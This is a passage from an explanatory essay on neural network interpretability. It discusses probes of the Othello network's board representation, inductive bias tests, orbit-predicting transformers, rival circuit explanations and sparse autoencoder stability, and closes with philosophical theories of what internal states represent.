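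These probes needed two layers because linear ones misread at least a fifth of the squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, by Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, showed that linear probes work much better when discs are labelled "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it is. Suppose one of the network's numbers is +1 when the disc on a square is "mine" and −1 when it is "yours". Then +1 means a black disc when Black is about to move and a white disc one turn later. No fixed weight on that number can recover the colour, because the weight would have to change sign every turn. Linear probes classified up to 99.6% of the squares correctly with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with 75% with "black", "white" and "empty".

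The new labels also made the interventions simpler. Li and colleagues had adjusted the activations in many small steps, but Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours", a fixed list of numbers, to the activations at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Removing a disc by the same method left an average of 0.02 errors.

When g had to be linear, the Othello network failed the definition if the discs in M were labelled black and white but passed if they were labelled "mine" and "yours", even though anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one board into the other. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found that the same kind of probe works even on a single-layer Othello network.

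Yuan and Søgaard asked whether the result depends on the design of the network. After training on the full set of random games, all seven language models they trained made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, those not pretrained on text had error rates between 2.8% and 5.5%. Yuan and Søgaard also looked for a linear map that aligns one model's activations with another's, instead of probing for the board. After alignment, the similarity between pairs of models ranged from about 69% to 97%.

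They regard this as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. That seems too strong, because the method compares models only with each other and never with the board. The aligned models were also trained on only 20,000 games each, and between 24% and 38% of their moves on random games were still illegal. They had not yet learned the rules, so a shared and accurate board can hardly explain all of their similarity. A smaller check provides more direct support, since the two best models had similar activations for neighbouring squares.

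### Local rules

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives the usual account of the Othello network, in which it first updates its representation of the board and then uses that representation to predict legal moves. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) likewise takes the interventions to show that the represented board "causally determines the model's outputs".

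If the network always worked out its moves from the board, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues checked this by finding the earliest layer where a probe gets all 64 squares right and the earliest layer that already yields all the legal moves. From about the thirtieth move onwards, the moves often came first, and this happened more often as the game went on. They suggest that the network has a shortcut for the endgame, when most of the few empty squares are legal moves. But changing the board in the activations still changed the predictions in endgames, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network apparently uses both the board and the shortcut.

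In a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, other researchers went further and concluded that the network had learned a "bag of heuristics", meaning many local rules and no coherent model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think the network does have a world model but accept that it also uses "a variety of brittle heuristics".

Finding local rules in the network doesn't by itself count against the claim that it represents the board. One unit seems to respond when a certain square is empty, the next square along the diagonal holds the opponent's disc, and the one after that holds the player's own, which makes the empty square a legal move. The game's own rule for legal moves is also local, and the unit needs to receive the contents of all three squares from earlier layers. A shortcut that got from the list of moves to the legal replies without using the contents of the squares would be a real rival to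 the board explanation, and the endgame results suggest that the network has some of those. The question of whether such shortcuts alone could explain the same network belongs to the general problem of rival explanations.

### Teaching the network something new

Another way to test for a world model is to examine the network's behavior instead of its activations. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, a 2024 study by Keyon Vafa and four colleagues, did this with networks trained on the turn-by-turn directions of taxi rides in New York. The networks almost always proposed turns that the real streets allow. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' routes, it contained many streets that don't exist. Forcing the networks to take detours also made some of them much worse at reaching the destination.

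The street-map study tested networks on the task they were trained for. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) instead tested how a trained network adapts to new tasks. Any learner that sees only a few examples has to guess the rest, and its *inductive bias* is the kind of guess it tends to make. If a network has learned the Othello board, then when it learns something new about positions, it should treat two games the same way if they have reached the same position.

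Their test is called the inductive bias probe, although it doesn't read activations as other probes do. For Othello, Vafa and colleagues collected many openings that reach the same board by different orders of moves, along with the partial games leading up to it. They flipped a coin for each board to give it the label 0 or 1, trained the network a little further on 100 labelled examples, and recorded its predictions for other games. Then they started again from the original network with new coin flips, a hundred times in all. From the predictions they calculate two scores:

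- *Respecting state* is the probability that two inputs in the same state get the same prediction.
- *Distinguishing state* is 1 minus the probability that two inputs in different states get the same prediction.

Suppose there are four inputs, with inputs 1 and 2 in state A and inputs 3 and 4 in state B. In three trials, the network predicts 1100, 0111 and 1110. Each trial has two pairs of inputs from the same state and four from different states.

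| Trial | State A | State B | Same-state pairs that agree | Different-state pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Total | | | 4 of 6 | 4 of 12 |

The score for respecting state is 4/6, or 2/3. The score for distinguishing state is 1 − 4/12, which is also 2/3.

An ideal learner would score 1 for respecting state. It would average only 1/2 for distinguishing state, because the labels are assigned by coin flip, so two different states get the same label half the time. The network in the example scores higher than the ideal on distinguishing, but this doesn't show that it has learned the states better. In the second and third trials, its prediction for one input differs from its predictions for other inputs in the same state, and all the differences between the states come from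 that input. A learner that always predicts 1 would respect state perfectly but score 0 for distinguishing, so the test needs both scores.

Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative learner would get. One of the networks they tested on Othello was a transformer, the design Li and colleagues used. Its top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time, but it scored only 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. A transformer of the same design trained only on the coin-flip tasks scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, training on Othello had not given the network any tendency to generalise according to the state of the board.

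The network seemed to group boards partly by their legal moves. Different boards often allow exactly the same moves, and the network's predictions were less likely to differ for such pairs (0.46) than for pairs with different legal moves (0.62). Vafa and colleagues also trained Othello networks to output the whole board and found that even when some squares were wrong, the legal moves on the predicted board were often all correct. Perhaps we should expect this, since the original training rewarded the networks only for getting the legal moves right.

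But some of their other results are more favourable to the network. When the new task was to say which colour had more discs, the transformer trained on Othello was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the one without that training. The Othello-trained transformer had evidently learned something useful about the board.

The tasks may partly explain the difference. Turning over one disc rarely changes which colour is ahead, but it means a new coin flip decides the board's label. A network that stores the 64 squares accurately may still tend to give similar boards the same label, which would lower its score for distinguishing. That tendency can't explain a low score for respecting state. If two games reach the same board and the network labels them differently, its predictions must depend on something other than the board, such as the order of the moves.

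### Orbits and forces

Vafa and colleagues modelled one of their experiments on the step from Kepler to Newton. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between two bodies that is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers wanted to know whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's force law.

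"What Has a Foundation Model Found?" (Vafa et al., 2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on systems it hadn't seen, but it did badly on the inductive bias probe. After further training on new quantities that depended on the masses, positions and velocities, its predictions were often similar for very different states and different for similar ones.

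They then trained it further to predict the strength of the force on a planet, and used a program that searches for a formula to fit its answers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One of them was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

in which the distance doesn't appear at all. As a check, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple predictor that copies the answers from the most similar known cases. The formula search then recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the method is able to find the law when the predictions follow it.

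The network failed to work out the force even though Vafa and colleagues included two known forces from every test orbit in the training data. The force depends on the planet's mass, but an orbit gives almost no information about that mass, since a light planet and a heavy one follow practically the same path around a sun. The known forces made up for this. The masses don't change along an orbit, so the network only had to work out how the force varies with distance.

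In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) offered an explanation based on how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate word. At the start of training, neighbouring intervals are no more related for the network than distant ones, so it has to learn which positions are close together. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly learned this. A linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of 0.86, and this imprecision makes it hard for the network to calculate distances, let alone forces.

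They therefore gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the positions during training fixed this, but the networks still did not use Newton's laws. When the networks could use the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the forces less accurately (about 0.9). These networks seemed to fit a curve to the past positions and continue it, as Kepler might have done.

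Newton's approach appeared when Liu and colleagues restricted the network to the last two positions. Two positions are enough to predict the next one because Newton's laws determine a planet's acceleration from where it is. Suppose that along one axis the planet was at 1.00 and is now at 1.10. Without any force, it would reach 1.20 next. If it reaches 1.18 instead, the missing 0.02 is the effect of gravity. A network with only two positions can't fit an ellipse to the past orbit, so it needs to calculate something like that correction. With this restriction, probes found the forces with an R² of about 0.999, and the fit for the ellipse dropped to about 0.9.

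So the failure in the original experiment was not a fixed limit of transformers. It is less certain what else the result shows. Liu and colleagues used a single planet, a sun of constant mass and one time interval, so their networks never had to deal with different masses. They reported the best probe result from any layer and did not change the activations to test whether the predictions depend on the forces. They also didn't run the inductive bias probe, so it is unclear whether a network with Newtonian forces in its activations would use them for new tasks.

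Liu and colleagues chose a limit of two positions because they already knew Newton's laws. Someone studying an unfamiliar system would not know the laws in advance, and choosing the limit by predictive accuracy would have misled her, since the networks with 100 positions predicted the orbits better. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian networks would perform better in situations unlike their training data, which further experiments could test.

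### One game, two verdicts

The Othello network has a world model by the standards of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. A linear probe can read the board from its activations. The world model counts as learned, at least for the colours of the discs, because no weighted sum of the moves gives those. It counts as emergent because different boards can allow the same legal moves, so nobody could reconstruct the board from the network's predictions. It is also causal, although the shortcuts in the endgame mean it doesn't explain every prediction. But a transformer trained on the same game does poorly by the standards of Vafa and colleagues. It has at best a weak tendency to generalise according to the state of the board, no stronger than that of a transformer that never learned to play.

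Some of this disagreement may come from the details of the experiments. The network that passed has eight layers and the one that did badly has twelve, so a good next step would be to run both tests on the same network. A researcher could also train an Othello network on the coin-flip labels and then change the board represented in its activations. If the predicted label changed to match the new board, the network would be using the board for the new task, perhaps along with the order of the moves. Replacing the coin flips with labels that vary gradually from board to board would show how much of the low score for distinguishing state comes from the arbitrary labels.

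More examples alone don't seem to help. When Vafa and colleagues used 500 labelled examples instead of 100, the transformer's score for distinguishing state rose from 0.62 to 0.85, but its score for respecting state fell from 0.70 to 0.58.

If these experiments showed that a network encodes the board, uses that information to choose legal moves, and doesn't rely on it when learning something new, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg could still say that the network has a world model, and Vafa and colleagues could still say that it hasn't acquired one, while agreeing on every measurement. Neither conclusion would settle whether the network understands Othello. Which definition to choose depends on what the term is for. A researcher who wants to explain or control the network's moves needs to know what information its activations contain and which parts of it affect those moves. Someone who hopes that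 a network trained on orbits will help with other problems in physics has more reason to care about how it generalises.

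## Checking whether a rival explanation fits the same network

When researchers edited the Othello network's activations to change a disc, the network's predictions changed to match. This evidence fits the explanation that the network keeps track of the board, but another explanation might fit equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in the same sense. They found that even tiny networks usually have many explanations that pass the standard tests perfectly.

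### Two routes to an explanation

An explanation of this kind consists of an algorithm and a claim about where in the network each step happens. Some researchers begin with the location and look for a circuit, a subset of the network's units and connections that gives the same outputs as the whole network when they remove everything else. Then they try to interpret each unit in the circuit.

Others start by writing down the algorithm's intermediate steps. They search the network's activations for states that might correspond to those steps, and test each proposed match with interchange interventions. For each intervention, they run the network on two inputs, a base and a source. Then they rerun the base input, replacing the activations that supposedly hold the value of one step with those from the source run. They make the same swap in the algorithm by giving that step the value it has for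 the source input. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

This is much more demanding than comparing ordinary outputs, because two correct algorithms for a task always give the same answers but usually respond differently when someone changes an intermediate step.

### Two algorithms in one small network

Exclusive-or, or XOR, takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. There are several ways to build it from simpler logic gates, including these:

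- NOT-BOTH: (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
- ONLY-ONE: (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

Both can fit the same network perfectly. Here is one small enough to check by hand. Its first hidden layer has three units,

r = max(0, a − b), s = max(0, b − a), t = max(0, a + b − 1),

and its second has two,

p = r + s + t, q = t.

The output is p − q, and anything above zero counts as 1.

| a, b | r, s, t | p, q | Output |
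|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |

Unit p matches the "a OR b" step of NOT-BOTH, since it is 1 when at least one input is 1, and unit q matches the "a AND b" step, since it is 1 when both are. If we run the network on (0, 0) but copy in p from a run on (1, 1), the output becomes 1 − 0 = 1. The same swap in NOT-BOTH makes "a OR b" true and leaves "a AND b" false, which also gives 1. All the other swaps agree too, because p − q is positive only when p is 1 and q is 0, which is also the only case where NOT-BOTH gives 1.

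Units r and s match the steps of ONLY-ONE. If we copy r from a run on (1, 0) into the base run on (1, 1), r and t are both 1, so p is 2, q is 1 and the output is 1, as ONLY-ONE predicts. Because t counts equally towards p and q, it always cancels out, leaving an output of r + s, which is positive whenever r or s is 1. So both algorithms have an interchange intervention accuracy of 1.

For this network, the two algorithms don't seem to be real rivals, because a longer description covers both: the network works out r, s and t first, then p and q. But a researcher who had tested only one of them would have seen a perfect score and had no hint that the other would do equally well.

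Méloux and colleagues found the same thing in a network that had learned XOR from examples. It had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for them to try every possible circuit. They tested two algorithms for XOR and found perfect matches for both, with 159 ways of locating their steps in the activations. They also started from circuits instead and found 85 that compute XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

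One reason for the large number is that the network doesn't determine which of a unit's values count as true and which as false, so the researcher has to choose. Suppose a unit outputs a + b, which is 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four possible inputs. The unit computes OR if she puts the cut-off between 0 and 1, and AND if she puts it between 1 and 2. Each choice affects which interpretations are possible for the units in the next layer, so the possibilities multiply.

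These totals probably overstate the serious disagreement, because a circuit with one extra harmless connection counts as a new circuit, and the same algorithm in a slightly different place counts as a new explanation. XOR also has only four inputs, so many explanations can fit it. But enlarging the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, at least up to four gates, perhaps because it left less spare capacity.

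In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers contained 3,209 circuits that each reproduced those layers' part of the computation. Nobody can search a large language model exhaustively, so nobody knows how many rival explanations fit it.

### Putnam's rock

Philosophers had already discussed an extreme version of this problem. According to Shagrir, Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states by fixed rules. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him implemented the word processor WordStar. If they were right, a rock would have the same computational organisation as a brain, and calling the mind a computation would explain nothing.

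The trick is to choose the mapping after the physical states have occurred. Suppose an automaton runs through the states A, B, A, B. A rock's atoms never return to exactly the same arrangement, so over four seconds the rock passes through four different physical states. Let A mean "state 1 or state 3" and B mean "state 2 or state 4". Under that mapping, the rock has also run through A, B, A, B. The trick is easier because the theorem, as *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) states it, covers only automata without input or output.

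Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that implementation requires much more than this. An automaton's rules also determine what it would have done from a different state, and a mapping based on one run of the rock leaves those cases out. Chalmers also required the automaton's states to have parts, each matching a separate part of the physical system, with the right causal relations between them. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) adds that computers are useful only because they are reliable across such cases.

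Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended the weaker claim that over a limited period any open system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton does on one particular run. Whatever this implies about minds, it doesn't threaten research on networks, because researchers can run a network again on other inputs. They can also use interchange interventions to test what would have happened if an intermediate step had come out differently. This seems to be the kind of evidence Chalmers asked for.

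### Mappings that fit any network

Interchange interventions are not enough, however, unless researchers limit how they map the algorithm onto the network. In the hand-made XOR network, each step corresponded to a single unit. Trained networks usually spread information over many units, so researchers first transform a layer's activations with a reversible function. They divide the result into parts, swap one part, and reverse the transformation. In the theory behind this method, *causal abstraction*, an algorithm is an abstraction of a network if some mapping between their states pairs interventions on the algorithm with interventions on the network that have the same effect.

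The theory doesn't limit the reversible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, under four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Each layer can produce every possible output, given the right activations.
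- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

Roughly speaking, activations that still identify the input contain enough information to compute any step of any algorithm. A flexible enough function can compute that step itself, then produce activations that make the network give the required answer. Powerful probes create the same difficulty when they compute the Othello board from a list of moves.

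*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's argument. It also describes a circuit that shows how strange a mapping can be. The circuit takes two pairs of objects and answers yes if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. In the circuit, one unit records whether the first pair matches, and another computes the final answer directly from all four objects. No unit records whether the second pair matches, but this can be worked out because the second pair matches exactly when the two units agree. With this mapping, and some elaborate rewiring to carry out the interventions, the circuit implements the natural algorithm.

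Sutter and colleagues showed that researchers can find overly flexible mappings in practice. They used Pythia, a family of small language models, and sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and picks the person who isn't giving. For a model with 410 million weights, a flexible mapping fitted this algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training, even at the start, when the weights were random. The model only began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps, so before then the close fit must have come from the mapping.

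With linear mappings, which in effect rotate the activations, the fit tracked the model's performance and came close to perfect only after full training. Restricting the mapping therefore restores much of the test's value. It also makes it informative again to ask where in the network a step of the algorithm occurs. On the task with two pairs, linear mappings fitted the natural algorithm much worse in a network's third layer than in earlier ones, while flexible mappings fitted it almost perfectly in every layer.

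But the restriction to linear mappings needs a justification, and Sutter and colleagues say they cannot give a formal one. A linear mapping will miss anything the network stores in a non-linear form. Even the linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too had learned some of the task.

Geiger and colleagues propose judging mappings by how well they generalise. They accept that a network implements an algorithm under any mapping that gives the right results for interventions, but they deny that this always explains the network's behaviour. If the natural algorithm explains how a child has learned to compare pairs of shapes and faces, she should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. Sutter and colleagues ran a similar test on the Pythia models, using names that were not in the mapping's training data, and the flexible mapping failed.

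In principle, the theorem guarantees a perfect mapping for the new names too, but that is little use to someone who has to learn the mapping from a limited number of examples. In the main experiments on pairs by Sutter's team, such mappings were difficult to learn for only one of the three algorithms, so Geiger and colleagues overstate the difficulty when they report that the team found them strikingly difficult to learn.

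### Features that depend on the random start

Sparse autoencoders are supposed to find a network's features without anyone proposing an algorithm first. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list. Each direction is a candidate feature, which researchers label by looking at the texts that activate it. Training begins with random weights. If activations had a single correct decomposition that the method could find, training from different random weights should produce the same features.

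Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random start. They counted two features as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles). For Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. Smaller autoencoders trained on a Pythia model shared 42%. Some unshared features had labels that predicted very well when the features would be active, so another run may not find the same feature even if its label is convincing.

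Later results are more encouraging. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the model, the number of features and the matching rule were different. Removing the unstable features did less damage to GPT-2's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

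As a group, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so they weren't just noise. This can happen because different sets of directions can describe the same region, just as any point on a flat field can be located by its distances north and east or by its distances north-east and south-east. Neither pair of directions is more correct. Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial activations from 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

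Retraining also exposes some features that are unrelated to what a model has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues used a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stability disappeared, although automatically generated labels could still score well. But stability doesn't prove that a network uses a feature, because a method's own biases can make it give the same answer every time. An older type of autoencoder was much more stable, with 81% of its features reappearing in nearly every run, yet it reconstructed the activations less accurately.

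### The same picture from different networks

Two networks can also behave identically but work differently inside. Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones should have offspring. Each picture came from a small network that takes a pixel's position and gives its colour. One of the pictures was a skull. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) took a second network with the same layout but random weights and trained it in the usual way to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical. Since each picture shows its network's output for every pixel, looking at more outputs wouldn't help tell the networks apart.

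Researchers can also draw the activity of each unit as a picture. In the bred network, these pictures were mostly symmetrical, and different units corresponded to different features, such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the pictures were irregular and patchy, with no symmetry until the last layer. Changing a single weight in the bred network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing one in the trained network only distorted the picture.

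Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internals a *fractured entangled representation*. "Fractured" means that the network handles one regularity, such as the symmetry of the face, in several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" means that things that should be independent affect each other.

To test the objection that the trained network might look just as orderly along different axes, Kumar and colleagues tried other axes and also changed the weights in random directions. The difference remained. They suspect that large language models have the same defect, but their evidence for this is much weaker. For example, GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese. Separate adding mechanisms would produce this pattern, but other faults could too.

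*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such cases as representations that are equivalent under observation but differ under intervention. The difference may also matter for learning. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained one network alongside a second that learned to compress its activations, and rewarded the first for making them easy to compress. The first network produced almost the same butterfly as an ordinary one, but its internal patterns were more regular.

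They also tried the method on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The best version reached 99% accuracy on unseen problems in about a twelfth of the usual number of training steps. This supports a link between regular internals and generalisation. But the ordinary network eventually solved the unseen problems too, so slower learning needn't lead to a worse solution.

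### Narrowing the choice

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend that researchers describe the whole class of explanations that their evidence cannot tell apart. Researchers should also say exactly what quantity they are estimating and which interventions they are considering. This makes it clearer which new experiment would rule out some of these explanations. For example, if sentiment and topic always change together in a researcher's texts, she can't tell which of them a feature tracks. She needs texts in which only one changes.

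In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half used wording that readers could take as stronger than the evidence. In a typical example, researchers find one set of units that affects some behaviour and call it "the" circuit. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", so it is better evidence of loose wording than of wrong results.

Another response is to require an explanation to meet several independent criteria. Méloux and colleagues favour this partly because simplicity alone did not single out one explanation in their networks. They also suggest that an explanation should justify leaving out any part of the network. These requirements would eliminate many rivals, but not all. In the hand-made XOR network, ignoring t can be justified under ONLY-ONE because t always cancels out, so both algorithms remain. Using several criteria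 also helps only to the extent that they are independent, as with Perrin's measurements of N.

Some researchers would stop looking for a unique explanation and ask only for prediction and control. Paulo and Belrose take this view of autoencoder features, which they call a "pragmatically useful decomposition". It resembles constructive empiricism, which requires a theory to be right only about what people can observe. Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test is evidence about other situations only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test and fail elsewhere. They are right about rivals that make different predictions somewhere, but the objection doesn't apply to rivals that always make the same predictions. Anyone who wants a network to be reliable in new conditions has to eliminate the first kind, whatever she thinks about truth.

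Many rival explanations predict different results, so ordinary experiments can rule them out. For example, the Othello network might have used only shortcuts to get from the list of moves to the legal replies. The interventions rule this out, because changing a disc in the activations changes the predictions even though the list stays the same. A control run on a random network, or a test with new names, can likewise show when the mapping, rather than the network, is doing the task.

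Experiments on outputs can't distinguish between two descriptions that carry the same information and predict the same result for every intervention. For example, they can't distinguish between different pairs of axes for the same plane unless later layers treat one pair differently. Méloux and colleagues compare such cases to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. A researcher can still prefer the description that is easier to recover with a linear probe, but she is then relying on a premise about what makes a description the network's own.

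In practice, researchers studying large models can test only the rival explanations they have thought of. Méloux and colleagues could list every circuit in the XOR network and count how many remained after testing. But in a language model, an explanation may fit better than three rivals while thousands more remain untested because nobody has thought of them.

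## Deciding what an internal state is about

Suppose researchers have ruled out every rival account of one mechanism in a language model. When the model reads a city's name, its activation moves along a certain direction, meaning that a fixed weighted sum of the activation's numbers is higher for cities farther north. Changing this sum makes the model name a different country, which shows that later layers use it. The researchers agree on all of this but still disagree about what the state represents.

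An internal state that gives a reading of 60 for "Oslo" could be about the place, and mean that Oslo lies at 60° north. It could be about the word, and mean that "Oslo" appears in the same kinds of text as "Helsinki" and "Bergen". Or it could be about what people write, and mean that they describe Oslo as lying at 60° north.

The three coincide for Oslo, but they can differ in other cases. St Petersburg used to be called Leningrad. If the state is about a place, the readings for the two names concern the same city, so if they differ, at least one is wrong. If the state is about words, the readings concern different things and can differ without either being wrong.

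A hypothetical small town called Ostby lies at 50° north, but a printer once put it at 60° and atlases have copied the error ever since. The latitude read from the model's internal state for Ostby is also 60°. The model is mistaken if that state is about the town's location, but right if it is about what people write. The activations are the same either way, so deciding whether the model has made a mistake requires a theory of content.

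### Room for error

Perhaps the simplest theory is that a state represents whatever reliably causes it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor explained in 1987 why this isn't enough. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate his argument with a brain state that occurs when someone sees a dog. The dog reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the image causes the brain state, so the theory doesn't determine which of these the state is about. A horse in poor light may cause the same state. We want to say that the person has mistaken a horse for a dog. But if the state is about whatever causes it, it is about anything that is either a dog or a horse in poor light, and the person has made no mistake. Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*. Landau and Keren raise it as an objection to the claim that separately trained models converge on reality.

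The latitude direction has the same problem. If a story set in Paris, Texas, mentions only "Paris", the reading may be about 49° north, the latitude of the French capital, although the Texan town is at about 34° north. The reading could be a mistake about the Texan town, or the state could be about "the French Paris, or any other Paris that the text doesn't identify", in which case the reading is correct.

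*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) sets out a theoretical limit on how well anyone can recover a speaker's meaning from words without their context. The limit applies even to the internal activations of a perfect learner with infinite training data. For example, if nothing in the text shows which Paris the writer meant, no state computed from the text can carry that information. The limit restricts how often a state can be correct, but it doesn't explain what would make the state correct.

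Fodor's own solution was to test which causal links depend on which. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain it, a cleverly painted mule can make someone think "zebra", but only because zebras cause that thought. The thought counts as being about zebras because the link to painted mules would disappear without the link to zebras, while the link to zebras would remain without the link to painted mules.

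Fodor's test handles the Texan Paris well, if the model gives it a reading of 49 only because of the French one. The test seems less helpful for deciding whether the state is about the place or the word. The city affects the model only through text, so if the model stopped responding to the word, the city would no longer affect it. But the model would still respond to the word if the city vanished, so by this test the state seems to be about the word.

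Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a model trained on text is still connected to the world. Cats cause people to write about cats, so a causal chain runs from cats to the model's activations, though it is longer than the one through a person's eyes. The thing represented also doesn't have to cause the representation. A barometer can represent a coming storm because a drop in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. These arguments show that the latitude state could be about the place, but not that it is, because the same chain also runs through words and what people write.

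### Quine's linguist

Fodor assumed that there is a correct answer to find, but W. V. Quine doubted this. In 1960 he imagined a linguist studying a language that no outsider has translated. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word could also mean "attached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in a rabbit's life", because whenever one of these is present, so are the others. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but she would have to translate "the same" too. If she translates it as "part of the same rabbit as", then "attached part of a rabbit" still works as a translation of "gavagai".

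Quine concluded that several complete translations could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact would make one of them correct. He called this the *indeterminacy of translation*. It is a stronger claim than underdetermination, which allows that one of the rival translations may still be true.

Quine-style rival interpretations of the latitude direction are easy to construct. A city's distance from the North Pole is 90° minus its latitude, so a city at 60° north is 30° from the Pole. A state that rises with latitude therefore falls with distance from the Pole, and no intervention can change one without the other. This ambiguity is probably harmless, because the two descriptions are true in exactly the same cases.

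Another rival interpretation is that everything the model seems to represent carries the qualifier "according to what people write." This interpretation matters more because whether the model is wrong about Ostby depends on whether the qualifier belongs there.

### Information, usability and use

Much of the confusion about representation comes from researchers using the word for different things. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort its uses in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science into three levels. They don't rank the levels, because each suits a different kind of research.

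At Level 1, a state represents anything it carries information about, meaning anything it is statistically dependent on. A person's heart rate represents her excitement, and the latitude direction represents the place, the word and the text all together. No state counts as mistaken at this level. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the image will reach left for an object on her right, and it is natural to say that her visual system misrepresents where the object is. But her brain states carry as much information about the object as before.

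At Level 2, the information must also be useful for the system's goals and in a format the system could use. Researchers often test the format with a linear probe. Adding a goal makes mistakes possible. If an area of the brain responds the same way to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces, then at Level 1 it represents "face or outlet". But if its task is to identify other people, its response to an outlet is an error.

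The researcher chooses the task, and Baker and colleagues say that Level 2 offers no way to settle disagreements about that choice. What a language model does can reasonably be described as "say where the city is" or as "predict the next word", and the reading for Ostby is a mistake only under the first description.

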